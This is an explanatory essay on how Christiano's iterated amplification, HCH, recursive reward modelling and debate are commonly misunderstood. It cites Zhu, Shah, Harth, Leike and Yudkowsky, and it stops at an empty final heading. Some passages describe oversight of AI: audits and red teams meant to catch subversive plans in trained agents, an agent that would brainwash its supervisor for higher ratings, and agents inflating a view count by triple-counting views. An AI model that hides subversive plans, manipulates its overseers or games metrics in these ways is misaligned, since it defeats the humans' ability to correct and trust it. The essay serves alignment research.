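Zhu expects Christiano's AI assistants to think, roughly, in ways that an HCH would approve of. He warns that the exact relationship between HCH and the agents that IDA produces is "confusing and very commonly misunderstood". In his account of the process, "there is never any agent whose cognition resembles an HCH". Distillation produces general reinforcement learning agents, which need not reason by posing questions to copies of themselves. The process most resembles HCH during amplification, when copies of the current agent divide a task among themselves.

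Zhu also objects to the usual picture of HCH as an endless tree of people in boxes. He would replace the person in each box with a "corrigible" assistant, meaning one that is on its operators' side and extremely cautious about whether it is really helping them.

Zhu did not name anyone who held the misreading, but a commenter under the FAQ argued from a similar one. The commenter thought even the first assistants in Christiano's plan would need technology close to uploading, which means running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. The commenter quoted Cotra's condition that distillation should produce a faster agent which "behaves as H would have behaved", and concluded that every step of IDA had to be able to upload a human.

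HCH does assume a perfect imitation of a human, but IDA can start from much less. Zhu's example of a first assistant is a question-answering system trained on Wikipedia, which its builders keep safe by limiting how long it can reflect. In *My understanding of how IDA works*, a page on Rice's personal wiki (Issawiki), the human begins by rating actions directly. The first model is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, like current machine learning systems. The commenter's confusion is somewhat understandable, because Cotra was describing what distillation would achieve if it worked perfectly.

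### Rice's two guesses

Rice asked under the FAQ how HCH differs from the amplification step of IDA. He had originally thought they differed in their helpers. A person in HCH consults copies of the same person, while the person in IDA consults agents from the previous round, which are weaker than a human early on and stronger later. Zhu's remark about the boxes made him doubt this. He then guessed that they differed in depth. In HCH, helpers can call on further helpers without limit, but Cotra describes only a human calling an assistant, never an assistant calling another.

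Both guesses are correct on the original definitions.

| | HCH | One amplification step | The agent after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the question? | A human | A human | A trained model |
| Who answers the parts? | Copies of the human, who have helpers too | Copies of the model from the previous round | Nobody; the model answers directly |
| How many levels of delegation? | No limit | One | None |
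| Can anyone run it? | No | Yes | Yes |

Rice didn't need to give up his guess about the helpers. Christiano's definition of HCH puts a human in every box, but the construction also works with something else in the boxes. Zhu uses the assistant that starts the training, and so writes about the HCH of a simple question-answering system. He doesn't follow his own advice consistently, as elsewhere in the FAQ he discusses the HCH of a human who doesn't know calculus.

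The guess about depth is correct for a single amplification, which adds one level of delegation. Over several rounds the levels accumulate, because each helper has already learned to do what a human and earlier helpers did together. When the person splits a list of eight numbers between two copies of A[2], they delegate only once, but each copy stands in for three people.

Shah's distinction between the base agent and the powerful agent explains why the helpers in HCH and IDA look different. When Hugh consults a copy of himself in HCH, the copy has a machine too, so Hugh is also consulting everyone below that copy. A trained helper in IDA stands in for all of them. Rice was comparing a base agent from HCH with a powerful agent from IDA.

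### Amplification that looks nothing like HCH

IDA doesn't have to aim at HCH. A reader asked Shah whether any amplification procedure, after a given number of rounds, approximates HCH with that many levels. Shah said no. If the human can ask only one question of one helper, training approximates a chain of people instead of a tree. If the procedure involves no helpers and gives the human more and more facts, the result looks nothing like HCH. He added that the canonical versions of iterated amplification do try to approximate HCH.

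The number of training rounds needed to add the eight numbers depends on how the task is divided. In a chain, the first person sets aside the 5 and asks a copy for the total of the other seven numbers. That copy sets aside the 2 and asks about the remaining six, and so on, until the seventh person adds the last two numbers. The chain uses seven people and seven additions, just like the tree, but it has seven levels instead of three. Training on chains would therefore take seven rounds to produce an agent that can add eight numbers, and after three rounds the agent could add only four.

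Someone who says that IDA approximates HCH is therefore describing a particular choice of amplification. Christiano's definition only requires amplification to produce a better policy.

### Same answers, different reasoning

Shah described IDA as training an agent to behave like an HCH of limited depth. Zhu wrote that no agent in the process resembles an HCH, which is compatible with Shah's description because Zhu was referring to how the agents think, not to what they do.

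For example, Zhu points out that an HCH could play Go by searching through an exponentially growing tree of moves. One person would list the legal moves and pass each resulting position to a copy, who would do the same. A trained network might choose the same moves by recognising patterns on the board, without any search, so an observer could not tell from the moves alone which method was used.

The reader who asked Shah about amplification procedures drew the same distinction. They thought that a distilled agent was unlikely to look anything like a tree inside, but that if the learning system were arbitrarily capable, the agent after a given number of rounds would have the same capabilities as an HCH tree of that depth. Shah answered, "That sounds right to me."

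Christiano's endorsement of the FAQ covers the claim about reasoning. The claim about behaviour rests on Shah's short reply and on Hubinger's analysis, in which the fixed point of imitative amplification is HCH. Both depend on perfect learning. Christiano also remarked that repeated amplification converges to something like HCH, but he was assuming no training between the amplification steps.

Real training would fall short of this ideal. According to Zhu, each distilled agent should be stronger than the one before it but much weaker than the amplified system that trains it, which he compares to taking two steps forward and one step back. The gap is deliberate, because it leaves the amplified system strong enough to recognise a subversive plan. On this account, an agent trained for three rounds would not match three full levels of HCH.

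The method of distillation also affects how well "approximates HCH" describes the result. Shah meant the version of IDA that uses imitation. Wei Dai (2019), in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, noted that summaries often describe distillation as supervised learning, whereas Christiano and others working on IDA usually had reinforcement learning in mind. An agent that learns from ratings is rewarded for highly rated answers, whether or not the tree of people would have given them. It may find one that nobody in the tree would have thought of but that they would all rate highly after checking it.

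Zhu's phrase, that the agent thinks in ways an HCH would approve of, fits this case better. A mathematician can approve of a proof without being able to find it. But Zhu said he was still confused about the sense in which an HCH approves of the agent's thinking, and about what this means for the agent's abilities. So the FAQ is good evidence that the trained agent isn't an HCH, but weaker evidence about how the two are related.

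The difference in reasoning matters because two systems can give the same outputs throughout training and different outputs on new inputs. Suppose A[3] was trained only on lists of single-digit numbers. Seven people who can add any two numbers could also add up a list of three-digit numbers, but A[3] might output nonsense.

Zhu lists the four open problems that Christiano considered most important, and three concern trained systems. Researchers would have to guarantee that distillation does not create a subversive subagent, determine what a network has learned by examining its internal workings, and define corrigibility precisely enough to prove that machine learning systems acquire and keep it. If the trained agent were an HCH, they could read its reasoning as a record of questions and answers. The fourth problem, which is closer to HCH, is whether people can safely decompose every task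 they care about.

### Weak and strong HCH

Zhu also mentioned that most people took "HCH" to mean weak HCH, whereas Christiano by then always meant strong HCH. These readers were using the definition of January 2016, and Christiano had since changed what he meant by the term. According to Shah, Christiano explained the change at the top of his post on strong HCH, so the correction came from him as well as from Zhu. But the weak definition reappeared on LessWrong in November 2018, some months after the FAQ.

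In Zhu's description of strong HCH, the people in the boxes can talk to each other directly and can read from and write to a shared external memory, whereas Christiano's version has dialogue and pointers to other agents. The two are probably roughly equivalent, because an agent that holds a fact can serve as memory for anyone who has a pointer to it. Zhu adds that strong HCH could compute anything a Turing machine can, and so doesn't have the limits imposed by weak HCH's structure.

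Those limits matter most for tasks that require people to build up knowledge. Zhu considered how the HCH of someone who knows no calculus could work out how to build a rocket. In weak HCH, a copy can pass on what it has learned only through its answer, and every new copy starts with only its question, so Zhu thought weak HCH would struggle with the task. He thought strong HCH might manage, because knowledge would accumulate in the shared memory while the people acted as workers, like ants in a colony. He was still somewhat confused about the details and wanted someone to work them out.

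A critic could therefore be right that knowledge cannot accumulate in HCH as defined in 2016 and still fail to address the version Christiano was defending in 2018. Replying that strong HCH has a memory doesn't settle the matter, since someone has to show that people who each understand only a fragment could use that memory.

Several of the eleven items in Dai's list are about terms that changed in the same way as "HCH", though none is about HCH itself. Christiano narrowed "alignment" to the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want, which he later called "intent alignment". He also stopped using "short-term preferences" and "narrow preferences" interchangeably. As Dai understood it, "act-based agent" used to mean a simple AI that tries to do the kind of thing a human would do. Most people now use it for an AI that tries to satisfy someone's short-term preferences as they would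 be after long reflection.

Dai wrote the list partly because he kept losing track of these discussions and falling back into confusions that Christiano had already cleared up. After one clarification, Dai strongly felt that Christiano had told him the same thing before, but could not remember when. Dai followed the discussions closely and still lost track of corrections, so a newcomer who had only the original posts was unlikely to find them.

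### HCH as one person thinking for a long time

People also commonly describe HCH as giving the answer a person would reach after thinking for a very long time. In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned this description in the comments under a post by Cotra. He and Cotra had been discussing how people could supervise a model with more knowledge than they have. Wentworth compared the problem to a business owner who needs a contract but knows little about law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants.

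Shah suggested letting the person who gives feedback think for longer. An owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as an expert. He wrote that this would usually be impractical, but that iterated amplification offered some hope of getting the same benefit from AI. Wentworth replied that he had understood iterated amplification to add more people rather than give one person more time.

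Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. The hope was that a team of, say, 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner could draft the contract as well as the expert. Wentworth later compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, in which underlings have underlings of their own and nobody thinks for long. The limited version that cousin_it had described to Christiano fits this picture, because no one in it works for more than a day, although it contains about three million years of work.

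Wentworth asked where the idea of long thinking had come from. Shah guessed he had picked it up from long comment threads between Christiano and others. Shimi traced it to Christiano's own posts. Before HCH had its name, Christiano defined his "considered judgment" about a question as what he would answer after spending a few days on it, with an oracle that could tell him his considered judgment about any other question. One person thinks for a few days, and the oracle supplies the rest. Shimi thought Christiano had clearly meant HCH to capture the judgment of someone who had thought for a long time, but Shimi left open whether it does.

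The FAQ is another likely source. Zhu wrote that HCH tries to capture what a person would think about a topic after an arbitrarily long time. To show what long reflection could achieve, he supposed that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. He also supposed that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years.

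HCH can easily supply that much time. Each person in cousin_it's version asks ten questions, so three more levels would raise the total from three million years to about three billion. But Zhu's argument is about one person who remembers the previous day's work every morning. A year of studying law also gives someone a feel for the subject that they could not fully write down, and a new copy would not inherit it.

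Zhu relied on the same comparison when he argued that weak HCH could do the work of an economy the size of the United States. He reasoned that it can imitate one person thinking for a long time, and therefore a team of such people, and therefore teams of teams. But a real economy depends on accumulated knowledge, and in his discussion of the rocket Zhu doubted that weak HCH could accumulate it.

Cotra used the example of buying a house to defend the comparison. With enough time, she could visit every neighbourhood in every city she would consider and judge each on safety, price, walkability and so on. With an army of clones, she could instead send one to examine each feature of each neighbourhood, and have others combine the reports on each neighbourhood and then compare neighbourhoods in pairs until a single choice reached her. Wentworth concluded that the argument assumes that problems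 can be broken into parts. Cotra agreed but narrowed the assumption, saying that in a larger alignment scheme, the question that has to break down into manageable parts is how good the AI's proposed action is.

Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, said he thought the hope was that many people, each thinking for a short time, could divide up their goals well enough to match one person thinking for a long time. He thought people had founded Ought to test this. Christiano replied, "That's what I have in mind." He wrote that one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will.

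Christiano also pointed out that it isn't clear what it would mean for a human to think for 10,000 years, and that HCH is one way to make the phrase precise. People tend to presume that a person who thinks for a long time stays aligned, but HCH would not automatically do so. He added that a human who somehow lived for 10,000 years wouldn't either.

Christiano partly corrected this misreading himself. He accepted the comparison as a description of what HCH would achieve if it worked, but using it as the definition assumes that the factored cognition hypothesis is true, at least for the questions that matter. Shah came to a similar view in the exchange, saying that the comparison did not need to be literally true because the safety argument only requires a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found that claim easier to accept, since it doesn't suggest that HCH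 is built like one person's thinking.

### What amplification and distillation each contribute

A smaller dispute about the two halves of IDA arose under the post *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*. Nguyen wrote it in the summer of 2019, after about four weeks' work during a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and published it unrevised a year later. Nguyen had no background in machine learning or AI safety and had not checked all of the content with anyone working on IDA. The post opens with a warning that it might be wrong in important ways.

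Nguyen explained that HCH would take too much computation to run, so IDA has to alternate amplification with distillation. A commenter objected that Nguyen's post treated amplification as the step that adds capability and distillation as the step that saves computation. The commenter had learned from a conversation with Shah that amplification is also meant to save computation, because a model learns more quickly from an amplified system's answers than from an unaided human's. Otherwise, the commenter reasoned, researchers could just try to imitate humans.

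Nguyen's division of labour is accurate for a single round, in which amplification gives better but slower answers and distillation makes them fast. The commenter's point becomes clear only over a whole training run.

AlphaGo Zero shows how amplification can save computation. Its search takes a lot of computation, but it gives the network a better move to learn from in every position. Without the search, the network would have to learn which moves were good from wins and losses alone, which would probably take many more games. Similarly, a model learning to add eight numbers should need far less practice if it is trained on correct totals than if it guesses totals and is trained only on whether each guess was right.

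Distillation in turn reduces the number of people needed for the next amplification. Without trained models, seven people have to work together to add a list of eight numbers correctly. With A[2], one person can do it with two calls to the model. For a list of 128 numbers, A[6] reduces the number of people from 127 to one.

Distillation also does more than save computation, since in Zhu's account most of the assurance that an agent is aligned comes from how the distillation step trains it. Christiano had not endorsed anyone's position in this dispute. The correction comes from a third-party commenter, who was reporting a conversation with Shah and asking Nguyen to confirm it. The commenter called the point one of the most confusing things about IDA and was still not sure they fully understood it.

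## Approval, imitation and decomposition: three further confusions

A new model in IDA can learn by copying the composite of the human and the old model, or by looking for answers that the composite would rate highly. Readers who assume that it always copies miss how IDA relates to approval-directed agents, because choosing what an overseer would rate highly is the part of that design that IDA keeps.

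### Copying a person and pleasing one

An imitator predicts what Hugh would do and does it, whereas an approval-directed agent takes the action it expects Hugh to rate most highly. Both learn from a person and neither has a long-term goal of its own, so their resemblance is easy to overstate. In a forum discussion of goal-directed AI, one commenter reread Christiano's 2014 post and thought approval-direction sounded "a lot like applying imitation learning to humans", with the human sped up. Someone who compared it with the standard imitation techniques found that none exactly matched, but thought the category was broad enough to include it.

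The two coincide in one case. If Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, and Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, then Arthur does what Hugh instructs, as Christiano noted in 2014. They differ when Arthur and Hugh have different abilities, which is the subject of Christiano's *Against mimicry*.

Christiano calls the imitator a copycat. It is attractive because it never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. He thought several objections to it were weaker than they looked. For example, if the user is bad at the task, the copycat could imitate the user working with an AI assistant, which is the composite in IDA. His serious objection was that a machine can be superhuman in many respects and still unable to do some things the way a person does.

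Suppose a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5 per cent. A robot can stack the blocks in 10 seconds, or knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But if imitation is measured by how often the robot does what the person does, the robot does best by failing every time, because failing matches the person in 5 per cent of trials and stacking slowly never does. Christiano points out that two other natural measures give the same result, namely the KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) and the difficulty of telling the robot's behaviour from the person's.

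Ratings avoid this problem. Hugh can give a slow stack 0.9 and a collapse 0, and an approval-directed robot will then stack the blocks slowly. Christiano responded by falling back on maximisation, for instance by having the robot maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this sensible but still hoped to avoid some of the problems of maximising. A system that searches for highly rated actions may find one that Hugh rates highly only because he has misunderstood it. Christiano compared the two methods again in *Imitation and justification*. Imitation is unlikely to satisfy a request literally in a way nobody wanted, but imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem.

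In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed a compromise between ratings and imitation. Ratings suit weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits systems powerful enough to imitate a person successfully. A real system might be able to manipulate its user but still be unable to imitate them. Hugh and Arthur therefore each perform the task while trying to look like the other, and a second AI system called Eva tries to tell them apart. In the block example, Hugh would learn to take 10 seconds, and the robot could then copy him. This only works if Hugh and Arthur can both do the task in a way that Eva can't distinguish. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur will not learn to move at all.

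### Ratings inside IDA

*Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes the assistants in Christiano's plan in terms close to those used in 2014. Each assistant optimises for short-term approval, roughly the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give an action if they had just seen it. The main change is that Hugh, the overseer, originally considered each action by himself, whereas in IDA he has a team of earlier agents to help him judge.

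Max-HCHᴬ combines this way of choosing with HCH's circular structure, while HCHᴾ combines that structure with imitation. The definitions imply that if IDA used ratings, and every round of training succeeded perfectly until further rounds changed nothing, the final agent would be a max-HCHᴬ, much as the fixed point of imitation is HCH.

The problem with mimicry is worst when the new model has to copy a person with many assistants, because together they are deliberately made stronger than the model. Christiano said in a comment that this case was his main motive for writing *Against mimicry*. A participant in an email conversation with Christiano, Hubinger and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, later gave this as the reason Christiano and Ought had moved from imitation to approval. The participant explained that once the amplified overseer exceeds what the model can learn, copying HCH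 as closely as possible gives poor results, unless researchers find a rather sophisticated meaning for "closely". Saunders still leaned towards using imitation where possible.

Many readers missed the role of ratings. Zhu lists as a common misconception the idea that the agenda consists only of running an assistant for longer, training a new assistant to imitate the result, and repeating this, as in AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky also treats exact imitation as central in his critique. The misreading is understandable, because Cotra's introduction uses AlphaGo Zero as its model and Shah considered the imitation version canonical. Zhu accepts that the comparison captures a key idea about how the assistants become more capable, but it omits most of what should keep them aligned.

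In Zhu's account, imitation mainly gets the new agent started. Most of the training for alignment uses semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises on many tasks but sees the reward for only some of its attempts. The amplified system helps to specify that reward. It also questions the agent about why it acted, at any level of detail, and punishes any sign of a subversive plan. Because thorough questioning takes a lot of resources, it happens at random, like a tax audit, with penalties severe enough to deter the agent. Earlier assistants do most of the inspecting. Zhu admits that nothing guarantees that the agent's answers describe its real reasoning, and he calls producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary reasoning a major open problem.

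The comparison also omits the work on robustness. Red teams invent situations that would tempt the agent to act subversively. Reliability amplification combines agents that are right, say, 80 per cent of the time into a group that is almost always right. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three such agents would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and a vote of five about 94 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a simple vote would probably help less. Security amplification reduces the number of inputs, such as weirdly compelling arguments, that make the whole group "go insane". AlphaGo Zero didn't need an overseer's judgment because the rules of Go determine who has won.

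Approval-direction can also be separated from IDA. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has never believed that IDA's algorithms would work very well, but in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to salvage the older idea without them. He builds on a comparison by Demski. An agent that wants a high rating from its supervisor has a reason to brainwash the supervisor. An approval-directed agent would give that plan a low score, because it judges plans by the supervisor's current standards, and the supervisor would currently object to being brainwashed.

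Byrnes thinks human pride can work this way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would like Hugh to think him honest but is reluctant to trick him into it, even if the trick were sure to succeed, because while planning it he imagines Hugh being appalled.

Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build an AI on this pattern. People can't inspect billions of plans, so a learned substitute would have to evaluate them, and its judgments might differ from the supervisor's. A substitute with only the supervisor's knowledge also could not evaluate a plan based on physics the supervisor has never heard of. Christiano's work on IDA offered ideas for solving both problems, so anyone who keeps approval-direction but drops IDA needs other solutions.

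### What can fill the amplification slot

In November 2018, Vika's post *New safety research agenda* linked to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a new paper by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. Dai asked in the comments whether the paper's proposal, recursive reward modelling, was a subset of Christiano's agenda. Leike wasn't entirely sure. He took amplification to be "a broad framework for training ML systems with a human in the loop", and named debate, factored cognition, recursive reward modelling and AlphaGo as instances. He added that it wasn't obvious to him what would not be an instance.

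Christiano replied with the same template that Cotra had described, in which amplification and distillation can each be any suitable procedure. The process must either start with something aligned or use an amplification step that works from any starting point. Amplification must also produce an expert that is "smart enough" compared with the agent it is training. Christiano liked the template because it splits one hard problem into two that look easier, although he expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

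Christiano then corrected two parts of Leike's description. He wrote that researchers could use factored cognition for amplification but might also study it for other reasons. He also wrote that a human isn't essential. He thought it reasonably likely that the process would start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning instead, though the resulting systems would presumably interact with people a great deal.

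Ought's definition is consistent with this, since it covers people who divide up a task without training any model. IDA is also possible without factored cognition. The FAQ mentions running an agent for much longer as one way to amplify it, which doesn't require splitting a task. But Christiano said the main candidates for amplification involve decomposition, so evidence about factored cognition matters a good deal to the versions of IDA that he and Ought were pursuing.

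*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes iterated amplification as building up a training signal by decomposing a problem and combining the solutions to its parts. This is accurate for the versions that use decomposition, but the description doesn't mention that amplification might use another method.

In a series of forum posts on factored cognition, Rafael Harth argued that the purpose of decomposition in IDA is alignment, not capability. If capability were all that mattered, he thought, a simpler scheme closer to AlphaZero would do. Decomposition breaks a problem that is too hard for a person to judge into steps that a person can judge. If the current model answers the smaller questions honestly and the person combines the answers correctly, the combined answer is a trustworthy example for the next model to learn from, and the same argument applies to the next round.

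Harth was explaining why anyone would choose what he called "stock IDA", in which a human does the decomposing, over other procedures that also increase capability. His point need not conflict with Christiano's definition, in which amplification is whatever increases capability.

Harth's argument works only if the agents working on each piece of a task know enough about the whole task's purpose. Zhu gives an example where they don't. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, so one group of aligned agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases the number by counting every view three times. Every agent is trying to help, but together they pursue the wrong goal. Christiano's agenda still left open how to add capability without creating this kind of misaligned behaviour.

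### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and his colleagues begin by training an agent A₁ on a person's evaluations of its work. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a second agent, A₂, which in turn helps with a third. Without assistants, a person training an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read each novel in full. Assistants can summarise the plot, follow how the characters develop, and check the spelling and the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants for them in the same way.

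The scheme fits Christiano's two steps, amplification and distillation. A person assisted by the earlier agent is the amplified overseer, and distillation means learning a model of that overseer's evaluations and using it to reward the new agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls the scheme an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of supervised or imitation learning. It uses the name "imitating expert reasoning" for what the group had first taken amplification to be. In that approach, a model learns an expert's reasoning, including steps the expert wouldn't normally make explicit, whereas recursive reward modelling only requires people to judge outcomes. The group thought imitating reasoning might produce agents that people could understand and trust more, but that it might also be less competitive.

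One reader in the thread confused the two, imagining that an agent asked for 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 would split the sum into 1 + 2 and 3 + 4. Leike answered that this was imitating expert reasoning. In recursive reward modelling, one agent attempts the whole task and another helps the person evaluate the attempt, so decomposition happens only in the evaluation. The reader said this cleared things up. With the eight numbers, an agent could use any method to propose 36, and a helper might then point out which subtotals a person should check.

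The evaluation has to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, the agent can write any ending that helps its score elsewhere. Leike and his colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for aspects the proposal leaves out. They left open whether mistakes would grow as they passed from earlier agents to later ones.

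The more recent *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* wrongly says that recursive reward modelling "removes humans from the loop entirely after the first iteration". In the original scheme, the person gives feedback in every round, though their share of the total work shrinks as the agents take on more of it.

### Debate

Christiano disagreed with Leike about debate. He said it isn't, on the face of it, an instance of iterated amplification, because it lacks the two alternating pieces. In debate, two agents learn by arguing against each other before a judge, and no stronger composite trains the next model. But Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, debate's inventor, believed that probably either both approaches would work or neither would, and that in this sense they were nearly equivalent. The two approaches therefore suggested similar research questions, which made Christiano and Irving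 somewhat more optimistic that the questions were good ones.

The example of the eight numbers shows why they might succeed or fail together. Suppose a debater claims that the total is 37 and explains that the first four numbers add up to 15 and the last four to 22. The opponent challenges the 22, and the debater defends it by saying that 3 + 8 is 11 and 6 + 4 is 11. The opponent then points to 6 + 4, and a judge who can only add two numbers sees that the claim is false. The tree of people performs seven additions, but the judge needs to check only one. A debate follows a single path through the tree, as Irving also remarked on a podcast. If nobody could split the sum into checkable parts, both the tree and the debate would fail.

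Harth went further. He thought debate, especially in the limit of very capable debaters, should be viewed as standard IDA plus a "decomposition oracle", which supplies the best way to split any question. He argued that if every person in an HCH tree could consult such an oracle, the tree and the debate would become almost identical. Harth was comparing idealised versions of the two schemes, in which training always succeeds, while Christiano was describing the training procedures. Debate's training procedure can therefore differ in structure from IDA's even if Harth is right about the idealised versions.

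The two disagree about whether the schemes must succeed or fail together. A debater who already knows the answer can choose the explanation that is easiest to check, but a person in HCH has to find the useful questions without knowing the answer. Harth's example is the proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is easy to follow once someone proposes that you can use any finite list of primes to construct a prime that isn't on it. Many people who had never seen the proof would not think to ask whether this was possible. Harth therefore conjectured that changing how decompositions are chosen could change how well a scheme works on harder problems.

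Harth later developed this into an argument against HCH. Someone who thinks about a problem for a hundred years can ask millions of questions, each informed by the answers to earlier ones. A person in HCH with only an hour can't go back and forth as often, and every insight from another person has to reach them as text. He thought that asking a copy for the best questions wouldn't remove the difficulty, because finding perfect questions should be roughly as hard as solving the problem.

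Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent, and thought that dialogue and pointers would solve only part of the problem. He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would fail to show people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook when none of them knew the subject and each had at most 30 minutes. He gave debate about an 80 per cent chance of not failing for fundamental reasons, but said this figure was inflated because practical problems might stop debate first. He put the chance that the ideal version of debate would work closer to 60 per cent. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can think debate and IDA are closely related and still expect different results from them.

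### Did the general framework invite the confusion?

| Proposal | What amplifies | What distils | Does it fit Christiano's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Search with the current network | Training the network to predict the search's choice | Yes |
| IDA with imitation | A person with copies of the current model | Training a model to imitate them | Yes |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person with agents that help to evaluate | Training an agent on a model of their evaluations | Yes |
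| Factored cognition | People or programs working on parts of a task | Nothing, unless someone adds training | Only as a way to fill the amplification slot |
| Debate | No separate step | No separate step | No, on the face of it |

The breadth of the framework probably contributed to the confusion. Leike had read Cotra's introduction and Christiano's latest paper, and had consulted Christiano while writing his own, but still couldn't say what iterated amplification excluded. Harth later gave the extreme example of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a model in small steps. If each step counts as amplification and distillation does nothing, every model trained this way is a product of IDA. Harth therefore said little about IDA in general and restricted his claims to the stock version.

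Readers also make the opposite mistake of equating the whole framework with decomposition. This more likely came from the examples, since nearly every introduction shows a person splitting a task into parts, and breadth can't explain it. Leike had first taken amplification to mean imitating an expert's reasoning, which was too narrow, and then included debate, which was too broad.

Christiano defended the framework as a tool for analysis. He thought people would probably train AI systems this way even if they never read his work, and pointed out that AlphaGo Zero and a similar method, Expert Iteration, had appeared around the same time. He said the framework narrowed the possibilities a lot compared with having no idea how anyone might train an aligned AI, and had made his own research concrete much faster.

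But a general description of what other people are likely to build can look like a claim to have invented it. Dai's question was partly about this. Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively, and Dai wanted to know what was new in DeepMind's version. Christiano said that, as he understood it, the DeepMind group had arrived at the idea mostly independently. He had not meant to claim ownership, and admitted that it was "probably naive" to hope to separate analysis from claiming credit without being much more careful. He hoped he hadn't made it too much harder for others to get credit for ideas that fit the framework.

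## Which idea the main critiques were aimed at

Christiano's framework was also hard to criticise because it was so broad. Critics had to guess who the human was, how long each copy could think and how the new model learned, and Christiano could truthfully answer that he had meant something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained about this in March 2018, in the most detailed critique of the approach. He saw many free variables and no consistent way to set them that made the whole scheme work. When he raised an objection, Christiano's answer often dealt with it but seemed to make another problem worse.

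Yudkowsky named capability amplification as his target and relied on descriptions of ALBA and IDA. He warned that he might be criticising a "potentially straw misunderstanding", and did not claim he could state Christiano's view to Christiano's satisfaction. He published the critique with Christiano's replies inserted, so for most of the objections, readers can check whether Christiano recognised the proposal as his own.

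### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Yudkowsky began by arguing that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned, a point he expected Christiano to accept. He adapted John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person can't use it to order the food they like because they don't know what the symbols mean.

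Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The phone numbers work like the pointers in strong HCH, and Yudkowsky had asked what the system would look like before training compressed it. So although he named amplification, his objection is about whether a large tree of people can divide up their thinking.

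Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. He asked how agents could invent this method if each started out knowing only arithmetic, could learn algebra by the end of the day, and was then shut down. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use, whereas people can grasp second derivatives through acceleration. The agents might succeed by blindly operating a computer that runs a smarter program, but then their good intentions would not affect what the program did. As he understood it, the first agents might also be less intelligent than an average person, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

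Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. But he denied arguing that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of these pressures, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing any, and repeat. He described the remaining dispute as one about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks. That dispute is about factored cognition and doesn't depend on a misreading of IDA.

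Shah's summary of this reply caused a further misunderstanding, because it gave Christiano's reason for optimism as the absence of any optimisation pressure to be unaligned. A commenter called this self-delusion, and Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he had not claimed to have achieved it. He listed three sources of pressure that he was still struggling with: optimisation that humans do deliberately to be competitive, selection among ideas that spread from person to person, and harmful scheming that sometimes arises in a human's own behaviour. The commenter replied that Christiano had never seriously grappled with any of them.

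### Running the same system for longer

Yudkowsky also doubted that AlphaGo was a good model for amplification, because it can use the rules of Go to judge its play. He imagined instead a Go network that chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for more steps. Someone trains a second network to predict the first one's internal state after 100 steps, then runs the first network for another 200 steps from the predicted state and trains again on the result. If the original network's moves stop improving after some number of steps, the whole scheme stops improving too, because it has no outside check on whether the moves are good.

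This objection doesn't involve people, decomposition or imitation of humans, so it applies to amplification in Christiano's general sense. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought even humans with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky was more comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos, but understood that training required too many examples for each person to work for even a month.

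The comparison with AlphaGo can also make IDA seem to be mainly about self-play, in which a system learns by playing against itself. Nguyen described it this way in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*. Christiano commented that his approach wasn't particularly related to self-play and that he wanted to compete with all of reinforcement learning, and deep learning more broadly.

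### Exact imitation

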